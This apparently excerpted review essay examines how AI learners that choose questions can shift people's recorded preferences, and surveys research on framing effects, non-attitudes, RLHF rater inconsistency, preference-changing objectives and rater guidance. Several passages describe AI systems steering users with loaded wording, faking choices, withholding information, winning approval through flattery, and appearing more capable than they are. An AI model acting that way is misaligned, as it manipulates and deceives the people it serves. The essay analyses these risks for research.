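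To see how this affects the incentive, suppose the right plan is worth 20 points to someone who favours X and 10 to someone who favours Y, and the wrong plan is worth nothing.

| How the learner counts its score | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| It treats the recorded answer as the preference | 15 | 17.75 |
| It uses the person's true preference | 12 | 11.5 |

The first learner gains 2.75 points by switching to the loaded wording, as in the earlier illustration, while the second loses half a point. Because the second learner's beliefs are correct on average, it can work out this loss in advance without seeing the true preference, and so it will ask the neutral question. If it did ask the loaded question, it would still book the wrong plan for 32.5% of people, because correct inference doesn't undo the wording's effect on the answers.

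### When the question-chooser knows more than the update rule

The argument assumes that the learner uses the same figures to choose questions and to interpret answers. Suppose instead that the part that updates beliefs uses 0.8 and 0.2 for every wording, while the part that chooses questions has learned the true figures. An "X" then always raises the belief to 0.8, and a "Y" always lowers it to 0.2. The loaded wording brings the average belief to 0.665, as it did for the learner with a false model, but now the part that chooses questions can predict this shift and use it to push the belief towards X.

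The learner also has an incentive to use the loaded wording. It believes that a booking after an "X" is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and a booking after a "Y" is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. It therefore expects the loaded wording to earn 14.2 points on average, compared with 12 for the neutral one, but the loaded wording actually earns 11.5. The learner picks the wording that serves people worse even though it is trying to maximise the person's true reward, as in an assistance game.

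Overcorrecting for loaded questions lets the choice of question shift the expected belief in the opposite direction. If the update rule treats the neutral question as though it were loaded, the expected belief in X drops to 0.362. A wrong prior can also make the expected belief depend on the question, even when the response model is perfect. Suppose only 30% of people favour X but the learner starts at 50%. Its belief in X will average 0.43 after the neutral question and 0.46 after the loaded one, because the less informative question leaves more of the mistaken prior in place. A question-chooser that detected this could raise the average belief in X by asking less informative questions.

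Designers can easily build such a gap by accident. In RLHF, they fit the reward model with a rule that has no term for how the replies were presented, then use trial and error to train the system that writes the replies. Trial and error can find a phrasing that influences people's answers without producing an estimate of that influence for the update rule to use. Using the same response model to choose questions and to interpret answers would help, but only with effects that the model can represent.

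In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much harm a small error in the model does. They first show that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the learner infers. The construction changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed, and they think this is unlikely in practice.

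Their second result is more encouraging. It assumes that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further (formally, strong log-concavity). The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, so a more accurate model gives a better guarantee. Experiments in grid worlds and a lunar landing game, some with real human demonstrations, supported this.

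That average, however, covers the situations people get into when they act for themselves, whereas a learner that asks questions chooses the situations. People don't arrange their mistakes to defeat a model, but a learner with thousands of phrasings to try will prefer those where the model's errors benefit the learner. A low average error is therefore much less reassuring when the learner chooses the questions than when it only observes.

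*Human irrationality* (2021) gives some support to the case for modelling bias. In its simulations, a known bias did fairly little harm to reward inference. Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the differences between kinds did when the learner knew which one it faced. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications.

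### Separating bias from preference

Some biases are easy to estimate. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge pairs of replies and tend to favour one position. It modifies the Bradley-Terry rule by adding a position effect when a reply comes first and subtracting it when the reply comes second. If a judge picks reply A 88% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second, A's lead is two points in the first order and one point in the second. The true lead is 1.5 points and the position effect is 0.5.

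Cai and colleagues prove exactly when a set of comparisons makes it possible to separate a reply's quality from the advantage of its position. Showing one pair in both orders is enough, provided that the comparisons link all the replies. If a developer compares a new model's reply only with older ones, and always shows the new one first, no analysis can separate the two effects. The method also relies on the fact that swapping two replies reverses the position effect without changing the replies, and a loaded question has no equivalent swap.

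*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) deals with biases that have no natural opposite, such as a liking for long replies. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds a number for each annotator, representing how much that person favours a particular attribute. A comparison then has less effect on training when the annotator picks a reply that their bias favours. In one test, simulated annotators were given a preference for replies signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured signature from 0.5 to 0.96, and the corrected method removed 81–95% of that shift. With real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in reply length that DPO caused.

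These are good results, but designers have to name the attribute in advance. They also have to decide how much of the annotators' shared preference for it counts as bias. Suppose two replies differ only in length, and two annotators pick the longer one 62% and 82% of the time. Those votes fit equally well if length is worth nothing and the annotators' biases are 0.5 and 1.5 points, or if length is worth half a point and the biases are 0 and 1. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the differences between annotators but not the level of bias they share. They call the choice of that level "a normative decision".

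Wording raises the same difficulty. In a split-ballot experiment on plans X and Y, 50% would say "X" to the supposedly neutral wording and 77.5% to the supposedly loaded one. These figures fit the original explanation, in which half of people favour X. They fit equally well if 77.5% favour X, everyone answers the second version truthfully, and the first version leads about a third of X's supporters not to say "X". A learner could predict every response rate perfectly and still not know which explanation is true.

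Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help, because the simplest ones include that people want exactly what they do, that they want the opposite and fail at every step, and that they want nothing and just behave that way. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which it can't get from observation alone. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related criticism of assistance games, which allow for uncertainty about which reward function a person has but not about whether the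 person has one.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use some fairly mild assumptions to infer preferences from choices that depend on the default. In their hypothetical example, 40% of a company's customers let it use their data when they must opt in, and 65% do when they must opt out. Suppose that customers are assigned to one policy or the other at random, that a default never pushes anyone away from the default option, and that anyone who would choose the same way under both policies prefers that choice. Then 40% want to share their data, 35% don't, and 25% go along with the default. Among the 75% who choose consistently, 53% prefer sharing.

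A question-chooser can move the answers of the remaining quarter, and the method can't determine what they want without further assumptions. They may well differ from the rest. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol. The method also fails if people make the same mistake under both versions. For plans X and Y, it would estimate X's share among consistent people at 69%. If the loaded wording only moves people towards X, the true share among them is 59%, because some of them answer both questions wrongly.

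*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) shows that even a complete and correct response model can fail to reveal a preference. In one example, a shopper is satisfied with either of her two favourite products and takes whichever she sees first, so no set of observations will reveal which she likes better. Another shopper picks the best available product on the first page of search results and looks at the second page only if nothing on the first is available. Trying different layouts does reveal this second shopper's favourites. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) suggests measuring response times as well, since how quickly people choose under opposing frames can help to show who is close to indifferent.

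### What watching and intervening can reveal

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked when an AI system could tell a biased user from an unbiased one. Their imaginary user repeatedly picks among options that succeed with fixed but unknown probabilities and learns from the results, while the system sees only the picks.

If the bias is static, so that the user misreads results at a fixed rate, the system can't detect it by watching the user's picks. A user who recognises every success but mistakes 40% of failures for successes will think an option that works half the time works 70% of the time. Their picks follow the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options do work that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds however long the system watches. In their simulations, classifiers given as many as 800 picks did no better than chance.

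Confirmation bias is different because the more the user believes in an option, the more of its failures they dismiss. A system can detect this by making the option fail several times in a row, since a biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased one would have given up. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the bias is strong enough when the user is nearly certain, a finite run of forced failures can identify it with as small an error as desired. In simulations, separating biased from unbiased users well took 16 rounds when the system also dictated the user's picks, and 27 when it waited for the user to choose the option.

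The system learns nothing about a static bias from the same test if the user never mistakes a failure for a success. It is still unknown which interventions would work for a user who sometimes does, like the one above, and whether watching alone could identify confirmation bias. The paper doesn't model the wording of questions, but a phrasing that shifts everyone's answers by a fixed amount seems closer to the static case, where the paper's results are mostly negative.

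All this evidence comes from simulated users. Biechy and colleagues say that sixteen failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. An intervention strong enough to expose a bias can also change what a person believes about the options, so a learner allowed to run such tests gains another way to steer that person.

An assistant can have reason to fabricate a choice even when it shares the person's goals completely. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies such assistants when they can also affect what the person sees. In one example, a user is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors, and only a little about the brand of an ordinary processor. Both machines have ordinary processors,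 so her choice would reveal only the minor preference. The assistant's best move is to make one of them look like a graphics machine. It then learns the preference that matters for later jobs and records it accurately, but only by showing her a choice that doesn't exist.

An accurate model of human error can also give the assistant a reason to withhold information. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two settings, one of which is worth nothing and the other either 1 or 7. She is more likely to make a mistake when the options are close in value. If the assistant tells her only which setting is better, she treats it as worth 4, the average, and averages about 3.93 points. If it also tells her by how much, she averages about 3.86, because she makes more mistakes when she learns that the difference is only 1.

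Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant doesn't need to fake a choice if it and the user can message each other freely, because the user can then just state her preference. But real messages take time. Asking is reasonable for one decision, they point out, but becomes a burden when there are many, while the faked choice requires no extra effort from the user.

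## The view that many preferences do not exist before the question

In an assistance game, the person has a preference before the machine asks anything. Many psychologists and survey researchers doubt that real people always do. In the earlier example, 50% chose plan X over plan Y with one wording and 77.5% with the other. Those figures also fit a population in which 22.5% firmly favour X, 22.5% firmly favour Y and 55% have no preference. The undecided would split evenly when the wording is neutral and all choose X when it is loaded. Neither wording would be more accurate for them, because they have no preference to report.

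If people form a preference only when they are asked about it, a learner that questions them can't avoid influencing their answers. It also can't correct for that influence, because there is no earlier preference to recover. Its designers have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Answers from people with no opinion

The American political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey in which the same people answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice in a row, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway, to be helpful or to hide their ignorance. Such answers are known as non-attitudes.

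Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, gives Converse's reasons for rejecting the idea that people had changed their minds. The overall split of opinion hardly moved, and answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people hold a fixed view and everyone else answers at random. If 65% of people repeat their answer, and random answerers do so half the time, only about 30% hold a fixed view (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65). The model also predicts that anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews is a random answerer, whose third answer should be unrelated to the second. This prediction was almost exactly right for a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, but other questions fitted the model less well.

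Several critics argued that most people had stable attitudes, which vague questions recorded badly. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose everyone favours plan X or plan Y, and the neutral question records each person's preference correctly 80% of the time. If repeated answers are independent, 68% of people will answer the same way twice. If instead 45% have firm preferences and the rest toss a coin, 72.5% will do so. Asking many more times would separate the two cases, but people remember their earlier answers.

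Smith thinks the sharp division is misleading. Between people who have never heard of an issue and people with settled views, there are some who form a sincere opinion on the spot and others whose thoughts are weak or confused. He also reports evidence of non-attitudes that doesn't depend on repeated questions. In a 1978 American survey, 4.7% of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but 22.4% chose that answer when the interviewer offered it as an option. In another study, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. A learner that never offers "I don't mind" will therefore record preferences for some people who have none.

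### Preferences built while answering

Someone without a ready preference may still form one when asked. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) begins with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", and Slovic thinks people's preferences are often like this. The learner with an accurate response model is like the first umpire, because it treats a preference as an existing fact that it measures imperfectly.

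Standard theories of rational choice require that preferences not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. Slovic reviews evidence that they depend on both. For example, people often choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they rejected. Psychologists call this "overpricing", but Slovic points out that the label doesn't imply that the choice was the true preference and the price a mistake.

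Ghafouri and colleagues describe one way this can happen, drawn from research on political opinion. People hold a mixture of considerations for and against something, and answer from whichever come to mind. Suppose a traveller has six reasons to like a remote hotel and four to dislike it, thinks of three at random and goes with the majority. The traveller will say yes two times in three. If the question mentions one of the attractions, so that only the other two reasons come up at random, the chance of a yes rises to five in six, even though the traveller answers truthfully both times and has learned nothing new about the hotel.

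One could say that this traveller has a weak preference for remote hotels. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that reading in many cases. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they think a learner can reasonably use that figure. But the percentage depends on which contexts are averaged, and a learner that chooses the wording of a question also chooses the context.

### Evidence from the ratings that train chatbots

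Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether annotators' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, which might differ in another context | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
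| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as a reply the annotator didn't read | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | Train on it |

Four checks have been proposed to distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences and shortcuts by annotators. Developers can ask the same question at another time, reword it, reverse the order of the replies, or compare answers to several questions about the same value. Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences, and answers that change with the order of the replies suggest that the annotator is taking shortcuts. Conflicting answers about one value may mean that the annotator has no position on it or has not settled on one. None of the checks will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful"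 to mean "informative" when the designers meant "supportive".

For the first check, they used PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified these by hand as 25 non-attitudes (57%), 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could come across as either balanced or evasive.

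The 57% is a share of the conflicts, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. It also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain them, but a careless annotator might produce the same scores. The overall rate of conflict in PRISM is also uncertain, at 20% of 683 similar pairs in the main analysis and 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold.

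To study wording, they used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. For three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one request was supposed to be clearly worse, but annotators rated it as less harmful by more than 15 points in 7.9% of 392 comparisons.

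For steering, the direction of these swings matters more than their size. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators moved by more than 30 points, but the swings cancelled out and the average rating changed by only about one point. A learner would gain little from choosing between those wordings unless it could predict which way each person would move. The reactor pair had a similar share of large swings, 24%, but the average was 15 points lower for one version, so a learner steering towards a lower rating could choose that version. However, a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the lower-rated version mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded less like sabotage. A supplementary survey also found a wording effect, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests.

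Ghafouri and colleagues then compared how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation in their appendix, with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts flipped when all five came from the consistent half and 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half. If the dataset has 150 prompts, the 18.6% appears to combine the two counts, and removing inconsistent annotators alone would flip about 11%.

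Either way, it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates everything in a theme as dangerous counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones may not. The comparison with each person's own ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Objections and replies

The most technical objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that a better statistical model of noise, such as one with separate terms for each annotator and item, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that an uninformative answer needs different treatment from one that is informative given the question's wording, and that the inconsistencies lean towards leniency instead of cancelling out. This reply is only partly convincing, because Converse's black-and-white model is itself a model of noise and has a separate class for people who have no opinion.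 But a noise model can't settle whether a preference formed under one wording should count for more than one formed under another.

Others may object that RLHF already works well and that errors average out over many annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that averaging removes random errors but may leave errors that depend on the wording or the content. They respond to the objection that inconsistent annotators are just inattentive by pointing out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

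They estimate that a small check, repeating 5% of the items, would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They accept that human ratings may become less important as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers or on synthetic data, but they expect safety training and personalisation to keep using them. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

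### Models in which the reward function can change

A system can change a preference as well as help to form one. Carroll and colleagues study this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state, and one fixed reward function. In the dynamic version, the person also has a cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, Rθ, and the system's action a can change both the world and the person:

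T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ while the person moves from θ to θ′. In an assistance game θ stays fixed, but here it may depend on what the system does.

If one policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and designers must decide which θ to use to evaluate each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this. In the earlier example of Bob, each showing of a conspiracy theory scores −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero.

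| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each step | The system converts him if it has at least three steps |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end | It converts him even if it has one step |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | It leaves him alone, but would keep an already converted Bob converted |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had without the system | It leaves him alone |
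| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | It leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob's at present, for the next step only | It leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers declare correct | It depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | It leaves him alone |

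The two objectives that convert Bob resemble common practice. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count clicks as they happen, which is a form of real-time reward. In RLHF, annotators judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, because a reply can win approval by changing the annotator's judgement through flattery or by hiding information.

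They also prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preference, real-time reward always favours influence if the system plans far enough ahead. This holds when the person's average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. If the change first lowers the total score by 100 points and then raises it by two points per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 50 steps. Shortening the system's horizon can remove this incentive but may create others. For example, a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it can't take into account that users will later lose trust in it.

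The objectives that spare Bob fail in other cases. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward will push him into poetry and keep him there, and so will one that uses the preferences he would have had without the system. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are safer, but they often permit only inaction. ParetoUD, which stands for "Pareto efficient" and "unambiguously desirable", rules out an action if even one version of the person objects to it.

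Bob's ratings could also describe influence that most people would approve of. Suppose Bob hates running but would love it after a few weeks, and the system nags him into it. The mathematics is identical, so whatever makes one change acceptable and the other objectionable must lie outside the model. The model also assigns a complete reward function to every cognitive state, so it fits people whose preferences change better than people who haven't formed a preference yet.

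### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will shape preferences and propose limits on how they may do it. Their model separates the system's action from what they call the interaction structure, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. They expect designers and institutions to control this structure. A learner that chooses its own questions controls part of the structure, so any limits would have to cover its questions as well as its actions.

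Kanwal and Tran suggest five limits. A system should not put someone's short-term wants into lasting conflict with their deeper commitments, and the person should be able to endorse the outcome later. The system should shift preferences only by a bounded amount, and it should not make factual errors worse. When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open. Kanwal and Tran call these limits "meta-preferences", which usually means preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't want to smoke. But they chose the five themselves, and they describe them as one possible set. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they do not specify the size of each limit.

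The rule about factual errors may be the easiest to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to decide which preference is right. It would prevent a system from converting Bob with false claims, but would still allow loaded wording that contains no falsehood.

### Rigging or helping someone decide

Suppose the 55% without a preference between plans X and Y come to favour whichever plan they name, and will really enjoy it. As in the assistance game, the right plan is worth 20 points to someone who favours X and 10 to someone who favours Y. The average is then 15 points with the neutral wording and 17.75 with the loaded one. When people had fixed preferences, a learner that aimed to satisfy them lost half a point by using the loaded wording. Now it gains 2.75 points, the same as a learner that treats its own records as the truth. An accurate response model no longer gives the learner a reason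 to avoid steering people, because those it steers will favour and enjoy the plan they were steered towards.

Part of the disagreement is factual. If the new preference fades before the trip, the person may never get the extra enjoyment, and asking again after a few weeks would help show whether the preference has lasted. If it does last, one needs a standard for telling rigging from help.

Reflective endorsement is an obvious standard to try. Kanwal and Tran measure how dissatisfied a person would be with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end, and require this to stay below a set level. This would rule out the case of the reluctant poet and many ordinary cases of regret. But the standard is easier to meet the more thoroughly a system changes someone, since a converted Bob would endorse his conversion and the travellers who came to favour X would endorse the loaded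 question.

A no-influence baseline avoids this by comparing the person with what they would have become otherwise. Kanwal and Tran write the difference at time t as

Δ(t) = d(E[θt | π], E[θt | π₀])

where π is the system's policy, π₀ is the baseline, and d is a measure of distance between the expected preferences. They limit both the change at each step and the total. The result depends on the baseline, which they say might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect harm, as in addiction. And because the formula compares averages, a system that pushed a person towards X or Y on the toss of a coin could register no influence at all. The unriggable condition has the same gap.

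The baseline has a more basic problem when preferences are constructed, because the undecided travellers would have had no preference between the plans without a question. The baseline then gives the learner nothing to follow. If the baseline is a standard questionnaire, as it could be for an uninfluenceable learner, answering the questionnaire forms the preference.

Consent would let people decide how much influence to accept. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Her earlier consent conflicts with her later consent. A request for consent is also a question, and its form can affect the answer, as with the opt-in and opt-out policies in Goldin and Reck's example.

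Preferences about preferences have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to let people rate a change from one reward function to another. Bob could then object to becoming a conspiracy theorist, whatever he would think afterwards. But a converted Bob could object just as strongly to being changed back, and someone who has never thought about such changes may form a view only when the system asks. The extension could still be useful, because people may have firmer views about being manipulated than about hotels. Kinder (2006), in *Belief systems today*, argues that researchers should pay at least as much attention to attitudes held with conviction as to non-attitudes.

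Another approach is to judge how a preference was formed. In *Valuing Environmental Resources*, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993) propose using decision analysis when asking people to value environmental resources. People break a complex choice into separate attributes and consider the trade-offs between them. A trip planner could similarly go through price, noise and distance with a traveller before asking for a choice. The planner's selection of attributes would still influence the answer, but the traveller would have considered more than the one attraction that a loaded question mentions.

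One can also check whether the learner's own stake determined the question. If plan Y became easier to satisfy and the planner then switched to wording that favoured Y, it would be choosing its words for the payoff. One can establish this without knowing what the traveller wanted beforehand. If the payoff is a hotel's commission, the switch is good evidence of rigging. If the payoff is the traveller's own future enjoyment, the planner is behaving much like a friend who talks someone into a trip they will love, and people disagree about how much a friend should persuade.

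## The view that people should be guided to answer as the learner assumes

A learner misinterprets people's answers when they don't follow the rule it assumes. Designers usually respond by improving the learner's model of how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead propose teaching people to answer by the rule the learner already assumes. They want to change how people turn a preference into an answer without changing the preference itself. If this works, the recorded preference gets closer to the real one, even though the designers have influenced every answer.

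Proponents of this view argue that no response model will ever fully match real people, who differ from one another and are hard to model. Even a perfect description of how people answer might be a poor basis for learning, so designers may want people to answer by a rule that allows simpler algorithms or needs less data.

### Rules for comparing two drives

The experiments used a driving game on a grid. The car loses a point for each move and gains a point for each coin. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either one ends the game. People saw two short drives, usually of three moves each, and said which they preferred.

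Suppose the goal is five moves away. Drive A picks up a coin but ends six moves from the goal, while drive B heads straight for the goal and ends two moves away. Under the partial return rule, people add up the points earned during each drive, so A is better, with −2 to B's −3. Under the regret rule, people judge how far each drive falls short of the best possible play. The best final score from the start is 50 − 5 = 45. After drive A it is −2 + 44 = 42, and after drive B it is still 45, so A has a regret of 3 and B has none. With these figures in place of the hidden scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% share choosing A under partial return and a 95% share choosing B under regret.

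Now suppose that most people choose B and the learner assumes partial return. The two drives have the same number of moves and differ only in the coin, so the learner will wrongly conclude that people dislike coins, even though the question was neutral and people answered sincerely.

Another rule, change in expected return, adds the points earned on the drive to the best expected score from where the car ends up, then subtracts the best expected score from where it started. In a game without chance, this is regret with the sign reversed. With chance, the two can differ, because change in expected return depends partly on luck, while regret depends on the quality of the decision. Consider a version with tunnels, where a car that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so the starting position is worth 40, and a tunnel that loses no points to enter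 leads with equal probability to a spot two moves from the goal or to a sheep. Entering it is worth (48 − 50) / 2 = −1 on average, which gives a regret of 41. But if the car comes out near the goal, its change in expected return is +8.

### What the guidance changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants how the game awards points, then randomly assigned them to a control group or to some form of guidance. The percentages below show how often the intended rule, applied without random error, predicted people's choices.

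| Form of guidance | Intended rule | People (guided / control) | Control | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on the screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
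| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Reworded question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Reworded question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed each drive's partial return or regret next to the picture. Nobody told people to use these figures, but their answers became much more consistent with them. The experiment was a proof of concept, because a real learner can't display figures that depend on the reward function it is trying to learn.

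Training doesn't have this problem. People learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on a dozen pairs with feedback, and were told how not to choose. For example, the partial return group was told to ignore whether a drive looked promising for later. Their answers then followed the rule much more closely. But the question also changed. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial return group saw "which path has the highest score so far?", which is closer to asking people for a calculation than asking what they want.

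The training was less reliable when people moved to a new game, with a spaceship and different points. Those who had learned partial return applied it there, but those who had learned regret answered no more in line with it than the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2, and the regret group also felt less able to work out the quantity it had learned. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already chose in line with regret 73% of the time.

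Rewording the question takes the least effort of the methods and is the closest to what a question-choosing learner could do. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about ten points. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no measurable effect on agreement with regret. In the game with tunnels, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to favour change in expected return, but it shifted answers significantly towards regret, by a measure that allows for random error in people's choices. The researchers had picked the wordings for the original game by voting among themselves, so a more systematic search might find stronger wordings, and also more side effects like this.

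The results of the smaller experiments call for some caution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded data from 19 of 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment, because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a drive that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable. The significance tests also count answers rather than people, although each group's 450 to 500 answers came from only nine or ten people. The effect of displaying figures is the most secure of these results because it is large and rests on many more participants.

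### Whether the learned reward function improved

Guiding people's answers is meant to produce a better reward function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by learning reward functions from samples of the answers and checking how often a car that maximised them drove almost perfectly, as measured by the game's real points. Showing people the figures usually helped. In other cases, the link between following the rule and learning the right reward function was weaker than the proposal implies.

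Training people in partial return made their answers fit the rule far better, but the learned reward functions were worse than the control group's, probably because of which questions were asked. When both drives last three moves, adding the same number of points to every move doesn't change the answer. It can still change the best strategy, because a car that earns points for moving can score more by never reaching the goal. Correcting this requires pairs in which one drive reaches the goal early, and the results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of that kind. A learner can therefore infer the wrong preference even from people who answer exactly as it assumes, if it asks them the wrong questions.

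Conversely, regret training made no difference to how well answers in the spaceship game fitted the rule, yet the reward functions learned from them were better than the control group's. The same was true of the question about decision-making. Some of this may be noise, since the comparison relies on reading graphs rather than on a formal test.

These findings apply most directly to tasks with many steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that developers mostly train chatbots on comparisons of single replies, for which the three rules give the same answer, but they expect their methods to matter more as language models learn from longer tasks.

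### Guidance can change beliefs too

People's answers often depend on what they believe about the system, as well as on what they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who thinks the car will drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road. If developers then train an imperfect car on that answer, it may go over the edge. In a human study, simple priming changed participants' beliefs about the system's abilities, and this significantly changed their preferences between paths.

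Two of the researchers' results favour guidance. Their simulations show that training often goes worse when people assume the system is perfect, and their theory bounds how much performance can suffer when a person's beliefs are close to the ideal ones. Designers could therefore improve the answers by telling people what the system can really do. But a learner could also exploit this effect. A car that scores more on short routes would gain by appearing more capable than it is, because people would then recommend the cliff road even though they value their safety as much as before.

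### Guidelines and rater training

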